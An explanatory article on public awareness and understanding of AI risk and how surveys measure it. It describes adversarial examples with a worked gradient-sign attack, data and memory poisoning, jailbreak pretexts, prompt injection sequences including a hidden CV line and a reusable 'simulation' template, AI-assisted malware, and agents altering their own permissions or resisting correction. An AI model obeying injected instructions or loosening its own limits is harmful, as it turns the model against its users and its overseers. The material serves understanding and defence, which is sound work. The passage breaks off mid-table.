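# Public awareness of AGI threats and public understanding of specific AI risks

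## The dangers in question and what it means to understand them

Public awareness of AI risk is the extent to which people outside the field have heard that artificial intelligence might do serious harm, or name it as a danger themselves. Public understanding is narrower. It is whether people can explain how a particular failure or attack happens, or recognise one when it happens in front of them. Pollsters have measured awareness and worry for years, and by autumn 2026 most Americans said they worried about AI threatening humanity. Far fewer researchers have tested understanding. Judging what people understand requires an account of the risks themselves, first the broad danger and then the particular ways in which AI systems fail.

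### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence* means AI well beyond that level. Neither term has a sharp boundary, since researchers disagree about which tasks count and whether the standard should be an average person or an expert. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. This includes a future in which people survive but can never again decide anything important, but not a war that kills many millions and from which humanity recovers.

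People fear harm on this scale for two different reasons. The first is misuse, in which a criminal group, a terrorist or a government uses a capable AI system to do harm that would otherwise be slow, expensive or impossible. The second is that the AI system itself might act against people. This fear stems from how developers make these systems. They train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called *weights*, until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The goals a system picks up this way may differ from those its developers intended, and a system far more capable than people might then resist correction because correction would interfere with its goals. Researchers dispute how likely this is. It also calls for different remedies from misuse, since arresting criminals would not prevent it.

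Misuse is the easier of the two to document. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) described a hacking system called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers had found on an exposed server. The system examined software updates, worked out which security weaknesses they repaired, and built attacks on computers that had not yet been updated. No hacker had to direct each step. The server also held data stolen from victims, though Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had broken into. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that attackers still mostly exploit known, unrepaired flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

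Specialists differ over which danger deserves more attention now. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, the computer engineer Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois called human bad actors who use AI the biggest current threat, ahead of AI systems going rogue. He held this view even though AI programs had escaped a company's test that July and broken into another firm's systems.

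Some AI dangers involve both misuse and loss of control. A computer *worm* is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic estimated in October 2026 that small AI models might be only months away from spreading this way between cheap, badly secured devices such as television boxes, taking days over each copy. They called the estimate rough because it rested on one type of gadget and one past network of hijacked devices. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, whose team had already built a prototype, stressed in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that a human launches the *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions such as sending mail or running code. After the launch, the agent can copy itself without further help. A person who fears such a worm therefore fears misuse and loss of control at once,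 and a survey question about AI threatening humanity will not separate the two.

Nobody can yet judge whether a respondent's forecast about AGI is right, but engineers know enough about how existing systems fail to check a respondent's explanation of those failures. These failures also bear on the dangers of AGI. If a sentence in an email can turn an agent against its user today, the same weakness would matter much more in a far more capable system that controlled a power grid or a laboratory.

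### Adversarial examples and data poisoning

An *adversarial attack* is any input or data that someone creates to make an AI system fail in a way the attacker wants. The type with the clearest mathematics is the *adversarial example*, an input changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a model produces the wrong output. For example, an altered photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to people, but the model labels it a dog.

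It is natural to suppose that a tiny change can have only a tiny effect. To see why this is wrong, take a very simple image classifier. It receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and goes by the total: above zero means "cat", below zero means "not cat". An attacker who repainted a few dots completely would leave a visible blemish. An attacker who shifts every dot by a very small amount, each in whichever direction does the most damage, leaves a picture that looks the same. The recipe is

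x' = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

Here x is the original input and x' the altered one. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Training lowers it, and the attacker tries to raise it. The *gradient* of the loss shows how fast the loss would rise if each input number rose a little on its own. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The small number ε (epsilon) sets the size of the step, which is the same for every input number. Researchers call this the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because it calculates the gradient only once.

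Suppose the classifier has 100 inputs, each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a certain picture scores +1.0, well above the threshold for "cat". The loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers each input whose weight is +0.1 and raises each input whose weight is −0.1. With a step of 0.11, each change takes 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.011 off the score. Together, the 100 changes lower the score by 1.1, from +1.0 to −0.1, and the classifier labels the picture "not cat".

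Random noise of the same size would have little effect. If each input moved up or down by 0.11 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by about 0.11, a tenth of what the attacker achieved. The attack works because its changes all push the score in the same direction. The step it needs also shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With 10,000 inputs, weights of the same size and the same starting score, a step of just over 0.001 would be enough, and an ordinary photograph has millions of dots.

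For this simple classifier, the recipe gives the worst possible change of its size. A real neural network stacks many layers of such sums with other operations between them, so its gradient varies with the input and the formula is only an approximation. Serious attackers therefore take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each. They need the model's weights to do this. An attacker who lacks them can often alter the picture using a similar model and then use it on the target, because models that have learned the same task tend to make the same mistakes.

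Adversarial examples change a model's input but not the model itself. *Data poisoning* corrupts the data that a model learns from or looks up while answering. For example, a spam filter might learn from messages that its users have marked as junk or legitimate. An attacker opens many accounts, sends them advertisements that all mention one invented brand, and marks every one legitimate. The next round of training shifts the filter's weights so that the brand name counts strongly in a message's favour. The filter still works as well as before on ordinary mail, so its owners find nothing wrong in routine tests. The attacker then sends everybody else real junk containing the brand name. Security researchers call such a planted trigger a *backdoor*.

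An attacker can poison an AI system without touching its training if the system looks things up. Many workplace assistants search a company's documents before they answer. Anyone who can edit one of those documents can change the answer a colleague gets, for instance by changing the account number on a page about paying suppliers. Some assistants also keep notes between conversations. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false rule planted in an assistant's memory may come back in a later session as trusted guidance, although it came from an untrusted source. By then, a defence that watches only for suspicious documents will miss it.

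### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Most people encounter AI as a *language model*, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies offer these programs as chatbots or assistants. Many attacks on language models consist of ordinary sentences, and few require the attacker to do any arithmetic.

Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with breaking into computers. A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to get a model to produce what it is built to refuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker with links to China who asked Google's model Gemini to find weaknesses in an already compromised system. Gemini declined to give details. The attacker then presented the work as part of a "capture-the-flag" contest, a game in which people break into practice machines to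 train their skills, and this time received useful answers. The attacker went on to open many other requests with the same story. An Iranian state group pretended to be a student working on a final university project. The May edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives examples of attackers who assigned the model a role, such as a senior security auditor, before making their request.

Pretexts like these work because a model decides whether to refuse based on the apparent purpose of a request, and the user supplies nearly all the evidence about that purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged that the same questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant. A model strict enough to refuse everyone who lies about their purpose would also refuse many students.

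In a *prompt injection* the user is honest and the attacker is somebody else. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. The sequence usually runs like this:

1. A user asks an assistant with access to a mailbox to summarise the morning's messages.
2. The software fetches the messages and puts their text into the model's input, next to the user's request.
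3. One message, from a stranger, contains a sentence addressed to the assistant and not to the user.
4. The model treats that sentence as part of its task and acts on it, with the user's own permissions.
5. The user gets a summary that looks normal.

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text. Markers divide the parts, and developers train models to give them different authority, but this learned distinction is less strict than the separation a bank's software enforces between the amount of a payment and the name of the payee. The Center for Internet Security, an American nonprofit, gave much the same explanation in *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), saying that current language models cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones. It therefore advised organisations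 to limit what AI tools can reach, require human approval before a tool runs code or deletes data, and train staff to recognise prompt injection attacks.

Whether a sentence is an attack depends on what the user asked for, so filtering out bad sentences cannot solve the problem. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that contains an order to send the completed report to an address below. An agent asked to summarise the document should treat that order as content to report, and if it obeys, the attack has succeeded. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the same order is legitimate. Attacks also vary in ways that affect who could notice them. The text may be visible on the page or sit in a part of the file that a browser never displays. It may be in plain English or in an encoding that the model can decode but a human reviewer cannot read. It may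 take effect at once or only when the user makes a certain kind of request. Chang and colleagues count nine such dimensions, and found that most of the nine test suites they examined covered only a small part of the range.

Specialists also use the vocabulary inconsistently. Google Threat Intelligence Group labelled role-playing jailbreaks "a simple form of prompt injection", which makes sense if the term covers any text that subverts a model's instructions. It is more useful to distinguish the two by the attacker, who is the user in a jailbreak and an outsider in a prompt injection. This distinction matters to ordinary people because someone who never tries to jailbreak a model can still be the victim of an injection.

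Criminals already use the technique. *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator about another Google report, describes malware called DUSTMAKER that uses prompt injection to make AI coding assistants run commands in the background. The malware hides in folders that few programmers have reason to open, where those assistants and other programming tools keep their settings.

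*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such attacks can succeed, using a public competition organised with several AI companies and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary job to do, and the contestant controlled one piece of the material it would read. In one, the contestant wrote part of a marketing email and had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. To succeed, the contestant had to make the agent take the harmful action and give the user no clue in its final answer that anything had happened. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the answer.

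The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against each of the 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants beat even Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

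Dziemian and colleagues treat these percentages as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in the world, because the contestants had advantages that a real attacker rarely has. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The models also date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. However, a real attacker can try repeatedly, and successes kept rising in step with attempts throughout the competition. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker would expect one success in every 200 tries.

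The measured success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the test. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 19.6% across 19 models, with a range from 3.2% to 41.9%. The agents worked through long tasks with free use of a computer's command line, and met the planted instructions in file names, configuration files and the output of other programs. An attack counted as successful if it influenced what the agent did, whether or not it stayed concealed, and the models included some small and old ones. The two sets of figures therefore do not conflict, but neither gives a general success rate for prompt injection. Explicit refusals, which might have alerted a user, occurred in no more than 1% of runs for any model tested.

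### What "self-modifying code" can mean

Self-modifying code is a program that changes its own instructions or settings while running. It is a good example of a risk that people can be aware of without understanding, because the term is used for three different things. They have different causes, and by late 2026 the evidence was much stronger for some than for others.

The oldest of these dangers is malicious software that rewrites itself to avoid detection. One way antivirus programs detect malware is by looking for the fingerprints of known malware. A program that rearranges its own code while doing the same job gets a new fingerprint. Virus writers achieved this decades ago with built-in scrambling routines, without AI. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a program it named PROMPTFLUX, which was designed to request new versions of its code from Gemini, a language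 model, written to evade antivirus software. One variant contained a request for a complete rewrite every hour. The analysts rated PROMPTFLUX experimental. In the samples they examined, its author had disabled the self-update function, and the program could not break into a victim's network or device.

PROMPTFLUX was meant to rewrite its own script, a short text file, using new wording from Gemini. Gemini itself did not change, but PROMPTFLUX is easy to misread as an AI that rewrites itself.

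The same Google report covered a second program, PROMPTSTEAL, which press accounts can easily confuse with the first. The Russian state hacking group APT28 used it in live operations against Ukraine. While posing as an image generator, PROMPTSTEAL asked a freely available Chinese model for one-line commands to collect documents and system information, then ran whatever came back. This was the first time Google's analysts had seen malware query a language model in a real operation. PROMPTSTEAL generated commands but did not change its own code. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) distinguished another program, HONESTCUE, from PROMPTFLUX because HONESTCUE called Gemini to write the next stage of an attack, not to update itself. In May, the group described HONESTCUE as seeking "self-modification" after all. The analysts' own description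 changed within three months, so it would be understandable for members of the public to confuse malware that generates commands or attack code with malware that modifies itself.

Later finds have not changed the balance much. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), Hultquist said in May that similar malware was in circulation but "mostly experimental". That September, Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) covered a program called CLOSEDQUORUM, which was built to have four commercial language models vote on a fixed menu of options (steal data, inject code, establish itself on the machine) and to carry out whichever got the most votes. Researchers at the security firm Cisco Talos confirmed from the code that the voting would work, but their copy held only dummy access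 keys, so they never saw it run from start to finish against a live target. CLOSEDQUORUM delegates decisions to AI, which is again different from rewriting itself. By late 2026, malware's use of language models in real attacks was well documented, while self-rewriting malware was documented mainly as experiments.

A separate meaning concerns an AI agent that changes its own code, settings or permissions. An agent consists of a model and the ordinary software around it, which includes files of standing instructions, a list of what the agent may do without asking, and a store of memories. An agent that can edit files can often edit some of these, which can change its limits without changing the model's weights. It might loosen a restriction because the restriction kept it from finishing its task, or because an outsider told it to. The second case has been recorded in products that people use.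 Chang and colleagues class some prompt injections as "agent modifying", and the publicly known attacks on real systems that they analyse include one that planted false rules in the memory of Microsoft's M365 Copilot. Dziemian and colleagues reproduce text that a contestant wrote in an attempt to make a coding agent start a tool with its permission checks turned off.

*Recursive self-improvement*, the meaning closest to fears about AGI, is AI helping to build better AI, which in turn helps to build still better AI. Each generation of systems writes code, designs experiments or produces training data for the next, and people then train a new model with new weights, so no running program has to edit itself. The worry is that each round might go faster than the last, until people could no longer follow or correct what was happening. By late 2026, AI systems wrote much of the code at the companies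 that develop them, so the loop existed in a loose form, with people still involved. How much it sped up progress was in dispute, and nobody had documented a loop that ran by itself.

Someone who tells an interviewer they have heard of AI rewriting its own code may therefore be thinking of a virus, an office assistant with altered settings, or an intelligence explosion, and the interviewer can't tell which from a "yes" alone.

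### Hearing of a risk, explaining it and spotting it

Suppose that a company uses an AI assistant to rank job applicants. One applicant adds a line to the CV in white text on a white background, telling any AI system that reads the file to rank this candidate first. The recruiter opens the file and sees an ordinary CV. The assistant processes the extracted text without its colour, so the hidden line appears alongside the degrees and previous jobs. The assistant follows the instruction and ranks the candidate first. Dziemian and colleagues collected a similar family of successful attacks, which opened with harmless material, such as a job application, and then turned to malicious commands. Nine contestants arrived at that pattern, and it worked on nine models.

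A recruiter can know about this danger at three levels. The lowest is awareness, which means the recruiter recognizes the term "prompt injection" or has seen something in the news about people tricking hiring software. Pollsters measure awareness when they ask whether people have heard of a risk or worry about it. People can easily claim awareness, even of a term they have never come across.

The next level is explaining the risk. A recruiter at this level can say that the assistant cannot reliably tell the applicant's text from the company's instructions, so an applicant can give it instructions through a CV. This explanation is more useful than a memorised definition because it applies to new cases. The recruiter can work out that a cover letter or an online portfolio would work just as well for the attacker, that the text need not be white, and that telling the assistant more sternly to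 be fair would not solve the problem. Researchers can test this understanding with questions that have right and wrong answers, or by asking people to describe the mechanism in their own words.

The third level is spotting the attack in practice. A recruiter with forty applications to get through, and no warning that anything is wrong, notices that a thin CV has come first, wonders why, looks at the extracted text and finds the line. For comparing studies, technical understanding includes being able both to explain a failure and to recognise one, but the two require different evidence. A questionnaire about prompt injection already draws respondents' attention to it. Only an experiment can show what people notice unprompted, for example one in which they work with an assistant without knowing that it is compromised.

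People do not always reach these levels in order, either. A recruiter who has never heard of prompt injection might distrust the ranking because the candidate lacks the required licence, while a security lecturer who explains it every term might accept the same ranking late on a Friday. The attack is also hard to recognise. Agents usually keep a record of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues observe that these records are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively, and that most users look only at the final answer. Showing users the hidden text would help, but Chang and colleagues caution that it does not ensure they will understand or reject it. A recruiter who found the white line might take it for a formatting error and ignore it.

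## How surveys measure awareness and knowledge

The same population can look well informed or ignorant about AI depending on how researchers ask the question. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They warned that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. They also found that researchers too rarely use validated measures, meaning questions whose answers have been checked against independent evidence.

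### Eight ways to ask about one risk

The table gives example wordings for asking about prompt injection in eight formats, starting with the one that demands least of the respondent. The last column gives the highest level of knowing (awareness, explaining or spotting) that an answer can show.

| Format | Illustrative question or task | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted concern | How worried are you that hidden text could turn an AI assistant against its user? | Awareness, weakly |
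| Stated probability | How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that this will happen to you next year? | Awareness, weakly |
| Self-rated knowledge | How much do you know about attacks on AI assistants? | Awareness |
| "Have you heard of" | Have you heard of prompt injection? | Awareness |
| Unprompted recall | What could go wrong if an AI assistant read your email? | Awareness, sometimes explaining |
| Knowledge test | Which of these four sentences describes a prompt injection? | Explaining, in part |
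| Scenario with an open answer | An assistant ranks a weak CV first. What might have happened? | Explaining |
| Observed behaviour | The respondent works with a compromised assistant, without warning. | Spotting |

Prompted concern is how worried people say they are after a survey describes a danger to them. Most polls about AI threatening humanity measure it. Someone who has never thought about hidden text in emails can still answer "somewhat worried", because the question introduces the idea and implies that it deserves some worry. The format works well for tracking concern over several years if the wording stays the same, but it cannot show whether respondents had heard of the danger before the interview.

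Asking for a probability makes answers easier to compare, since one person's "very worried" may be another's "somewhat". But many people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea, and few have a feel for the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. Averages can also hide a split among respondents. If 90 people out of 100 answer 1% and the other ten answer 50%, the mean is 5.9% and the median is 1%. A probability also doesn't show how the respondent thinks the harm would happen.

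Self-ratings of knowledge measure confidence, and people judge themselves by different standards. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025), in *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students*, tested 1,465 students in Germany, Britain and the United States and asked how much they agreed with statements such as "I have a good understanding of the basic principles of AI." The German students scored highest on the test but expressed the least confidence, so a survey that relied on self-ratings would have ranked them last.

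"Have you heard of" is the most direct question about awareness and among the cheapest to ask, but respondents can easily answer "yes" even when it isn't true.

With unprompted recall, respondents have to name the danger themselves, so they can't just agree to a suggestion. But this format understates awareness, because people mention whatever has been in the news or bothers them most, and stop after one or two items. A programmer who understands prompt injection may answer "job losses". Researchers also have to sort the replies, and "hackers could trick it" might count as prompt injection, a jailbreak or neither.

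A knowledge test has right and wrong answers, so it is the first format in the table that can reveal a mistaken belief. It only partly measures whether respondents can explain an idea, because choosing a good description from four options is easier than producing one. It also covers only what its designers thought to include.

In the scenario format, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have used, people read about an incident and say in their own words what went wrong or what they would do. Respondents cannot falsely claim to recognize a term or guess from a list of answers, and those who reason well can answer correctly without knowing the jargon. However, fluent writers tend to look better informed than they are, grading is slow, and respondents can tell from the story that something is wrong.

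Measuring whether people can spot a threat requires observing their behaviour in experiments. These cost a lot per person, so they tend to be small. Reactions can also be hard to interpret, because a participant who rejects a manipulated answer may have recognised an attack or may just have disliked the answer. People may take less care in a laboratory, where their own money is not at stake, or more care because they know that someone is watching. Researchers still need such experiments because, as Dreksler and colleagues point out, what people think does not translate directly into how they act.

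### False claims and lucky guesses

Some people say they have heard of things that do not exist. Psychologists call this *overclaiming* and usually address it by mixing invented terms with real ones. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a list of 150 names, events, books, products and other items, which respondents rate from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). The researchers invented 30 of the items and designed each to look plausible in its category.

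Someone who exaggerates will do so about real items as well as fakes, so counting the claimed fakes alone would waste information. Paulhus and colleagues therefore scored the answers with signal detection theory, a method for describing how well an observer tells a signal from noise. Its standard formulas are

accuracy (d′) = z(H) − z(F)

bias = ½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of real items a person claims to know, F is the share of fakes, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Suppose that Anna claims 75% of the real items and 50% of the fakes, while Ben claims 50% and 10%. Anna recognises more real items on a simple count. Her accuracy is only 0.67, though, against Ben's 1.28, because she says yes so readily (her bias is +0.34 and his is −0.64).

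In a preliminary trial with 44 students, accuracy correlated at 0.48 with scores on an intelligence test. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. Bias correlated at 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. The same students tended to overclaim in every subject, from physics to consumer products. In later studies, the bias measure still worked when the researchers warned people that some items were fake. Paulhus and Harms later used the same kind of list to measure ability (*Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, 2004).

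A pollster seldom has room for 150 items and has to correct the total for the whole sample. Take a hypothetical poll in which 60% of people claim to know "prompt injection" and 35% claim to know a term that the pollster invented. Assume that a share *k* of the sample really knows the term, and that everyone else claims it as readily as people claim the fake. Then

0.60 = k + (1 − k) × 0.35

k = (0.60 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.38

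So about 38% of the sample know the term, and another 22% falsely claim to know it. Subtracting the share who claim to know the fake term from the share who claim to know the real one would give 25%, which is too low under these assumptions because some people who claim to know the fake term also know the real one.

The corrected share depends heavily on which fake term the survey uses. If 20% of respondents had claimed to have heard of the fake term, the corrected share would be 50%, and if 45% had, it would be 27%. *Vocabulary overclaiming*, a study that combined people's claims with an objective test, raises this problem and adds that claiming a real term does not prove knowledge of it. Correcting for false claims is even harder with AI terms. "Prompt injection" combines two ordinary words, so an honest respondent may mistakenly feel sure they have seen it before. Specialists also coin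 terms so fast that an invented one may be in use by the time the poll appears. Even a perfect correction would show only how many people have heard of a term, not how many understand it.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, but here arithmetic supplies the rate of false success. A person who guesses blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time. The standard correction is

corrected score = R − W / (C − 1)

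where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options per question. Someone who knows 8 answers out of 20 and guesses the other 12 will, on average, get 3 of those right. That makes 11 right and 9 wrong, and 11 − 9/3 brings the score back to 8.

Hornberger and colleagues corrected each question separately for guessing. On a question about recognising a chatbot, 58% of students chose the right answer, and the correction reduced this to 44%. The calculation, (0.58 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), is the overclaiming formula with the 25% chance of a lucky guess replacing the claim rate for the fake item. Overall, the students got about 15 of 30 questions right, but they knew roughly 10 after allowing for guessing.

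Correcting test scores for guessing assumes that people who do not know the answer choose at random, which is often false. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) presents a test about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) reports scores on this test, corrected using the number of right answers, wrong answers and options. When Jin and colleagues tried out their questions, 27% of students correctly answered that a large language model generates text by predicting the next word. Corrected for guessing, the figure is 3%. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because students who got this question right also tended to do well on the rest of the test, which lucky guessers would not. A more likely explanation for the low score is that a wrong option, such as summarising web content, convinced students who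 would otherwise have guessed, in which case the formula subtracts too much.

### Who answers, and with what help

A *probability panel* is a group of people whom a polling organisation has recruited at random, for instance from a list of all home addresses, to take surveys. People with little interest in computers can be selected like everyone else, and some organisations lend them a tablet. An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed up themselves, usually for pay. Academic researchers often use Prolific, a website that pays members small sums to take part in studies, because it is quick and cheap.

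People who take paid surveys online tend to know more about technology than the general public. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, recruited 514 people in Germany through Prolific. Their average age was 33, and a fifth gave informatics or data science as their field, far above the share in the German workforce. The sample was adequate for building a test, which was its purpose, but it would badly overstate what Germans know about AI. Hornberger and colleagues and Jin and colleagues also used Prolific, and all their participants were students.

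Pollsters can partly correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting answers from underrepresented groups more heavily until the sample matches the census on age, sex and education. However, a 70-year-old who fills in online surveys for money probably knows more about chatbots than a 70-year-old who has no computer, and weighting by age cannot correct for that difference.

The *margin of error* covers a different problem, the luck of the draw in a random sample. For a share p among n people, the usual 95% margin is

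1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin of error for a result of 60% among 1,000 people is 3 percentage points either way, and for a subgroup of 250 it is 6 points. Corrections widen the margin. If one group of 1,000 had answered about "prompt injection" in the hypothetical poll and another 1,000 about the invented term, the margin around the corrected 38% would be more than 5 points. Strictly, the formula applies only to random samples. A margin of error quoted for an opt-in poll leaves out the main potential source of error, which is who signed up.

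Online surveys now also receive answers written by AI. Respondents can paste a chatbot's reply into a survey, and someone who wants many payments can have an AI agent fill in whole questionnaires. This adds noise to answers about worry and inflates scores on knowledge questions, because any good chatbot can explain prompt injection. Open-ended questions are otherwise the best test of whether a person can explain something, but they are also the easiest to hand to a chatbot. Markus and colleagues asked participants to promise not to look anything up, used scripts to detect when someone left the survey's browser tab, and excluded 32 people who failed attention checks. These measures would not detect someone looking up answers on a phone.

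### Scales and tests of AI literacy

Researchers who want more than a single question use ready-made instruments for *AI literacy*, the knowledge and skills that people need to use and judge AI systems. Most of these are self-report scales, on which people rate their own abilities. A typical statement, from a scale for teachers, is "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." Jin and colleagues cite an earlier review that counted 13 self-report instruments and three tests. Jones reviewed 39 studies of students in higher education and found that few had used an objective test. The most popular instrument in those studies was a self-report scale, the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale (AILS).

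Several objective tests now exist. One, by Hornberger and colleagues, has 30 questions on topics such as how machines learn from data and what AI does better than people. The researchers wrote it in 2022 and revised 12 questions after ChatGPT appeared. They later removed two questions that were unfairly easy for students from particular countries. In *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)*, Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues cut the test to 10 questions for surveys with limited time. Scores on the short and long versions have a correlation of 0.91, but the short version is too imprecise to judge individuals, so the researchers recommend it only for comparing groups.

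To build the AICOS test, Markus and colleagues pooled 282 questions from existing instruments and online courses, removed duplicates and badly worded questions, and added some of their own. They tried out 107 questions, and the final version has 51. GLAT was cut from 25 questions to 20. It is the most practical of the three tests. For instance, one question is about what to do when a customer service chatbot gives out old company policies.

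None of the published questions in AICOS or GLAT asks how an adversarial example, a jailbreak or a prompt injection works, and none concerns an AI system that changes its own code or settings. Hornberger and colleagues' list of question topics doesn't include these subjects either. The closest is a question on the "risks of AI". Markus and colleagues seem to have adopted that question for AICOS, where it asks about the central risks of using AI to predict crime. The correct answer is discrimination against suspects, and "vulnerability to hacking" is one of the wrong options.

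Another AICOS question describes something closer to an attack, but its answer key identifies the wrong cause. The question is about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, which became smarter as people chatted with it and was posting racist remarks within days. Respondents must say what the main problem may have been, and the answer scored as correct is biased training data. But Twitter users had deliberately tried to make Tay offensive. A respondent who knows this and sees it as a crude case of data poisoning might well choose "unexpected, problematic user interactions" and lose the point.

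GLAT includes a question about AGI in which students pick the ability that AGI would not need. The correct answer is predicting the future with perfect accuracy, and 85% got it right in the trial. The question is easy to solve by elimination, so this is weak evidence that students know what AGI means. Only 30% correctly answered another question, about why *alignment* (making AI systems act in line with human values) matters, and Jin and colleagues dropped it because it did too little to separate strong students from weak ones.

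Their reason for dropping it may help explain the wider gap. Test builders keep the questions that people with high overall scores tend to get right. If people can know a great deal about machine learning but little about attacks, test builders will see questions about attacks as defective and drop them. The frameworks behind the tests also matter. Hornberger and colleagues worked from a 2020 list of competencies and Jin and colleagues from a 2021 list, both written before the public had assistants that could read email.

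There is also an argument for leaving such questions out. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who wrote a test for schoolteachers, argue in *How to Assess AI Literacy* that many existing questions are too technical and may measure unfamiliarity with jargon instead of the ability to use AI sensibly. This is a fair objection to asking for a definition of "prompt injection", but it is much weaker against a question any teacher could follow, such as one that describes a CV with hidden text and asks what an AI assistant might do.

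### How far self-ratings match test scores

Self-ratings match test scores poorly. Zhang and colleagues gave 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers a self-report scale and a test that covered the same broad areas. Correlations between the parts of the scale and the parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Even at the highest correlation, self-ratings accounted for only about 6% of the differences in test scores.

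Part of the mismatch between self-reports and test scores comes from the instruments. Short tests are imprecise, which lowers correlations, but correcting for this raises the highest correlation only to about 0.3. The self-reports and tests also differ in content. One self-report statement, about always being cautious about the misuse of AI, describes an attitude that a knowledge test would not measure.

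Compared with their colleagues, 43 of the 288 teachers rated themselves high but scored low, while 59 rated themselves low but scored about average. Because the errors ran in both directions, researchers cannot correct self-ratings by subtracting the same amount from everyone's. Among teachers who had already learned something about AI, the largest group rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below. Organisers who gave them a self-report scale after a course might have counted them as successes.

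Other evidence points the same way but adds little. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.39 among students, which would mean that the more confident ones tended to know less. The result was not statistically significant, and the published figures imply only about a dozen students. Markus and colleagues were so sure that AICOS scores would correlate only weakly with self-ratings that they planned to count a correlation above 0.20 against their test.

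The Dunning–Kruger effect, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation, is a pattern in which the people who know least overrate themselves most. Researchers usually show it by subtracting each person's test score from their self-rating, but this would produce the same pattern even if the self-ratings were random. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study of Canadian adults, rejects the method because the difference is bound to correlate with the test score. If three people all rate themselves 60 out of 100 and score 30, 60 and 90, their gaps are +30, 0 and −30. The lowest scorer looks the most overconfident, although all three gave the same rating.

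The best reason to prefer tests is that their scores give some indication of what people can do. Jin and colleagues had 83 students in medicine, nursing and other health subjects interpret charts, first alone and then with a chatbot's help. Students with higher GLAT scores did better with the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for chart-reading skill and performance alone. Self-rated skill with ChatGPT did not predict performance. The link with GLAT was modest and only just statistically significant. The chatbot was also always set up to help the students, so the study did not test whether high scorers would notice if an attacker had manipulated it to harm them.

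## Opinion polls on catastrophic risk from AI

Nearly all polls about AI and human extinction measure prompted concern. A rare exception is a series of surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that works to raise public awareness of extinction risks. The surveys are small, but they give some idea of how often Americans mention AI unprompted when they think about how humanity might end.

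### Naming AI without a prompt

The Observatory asks respondents to list three events, most probable first, that they "believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Respondents count as aware if they list AI or a similar term, including "robots" or "computers" but not "technology". The 300 respondents, recruited through Prolific, are adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English.

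| Survey | Share naming AI | Margin of error | Change per month since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 points | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 points | +1.25 points |
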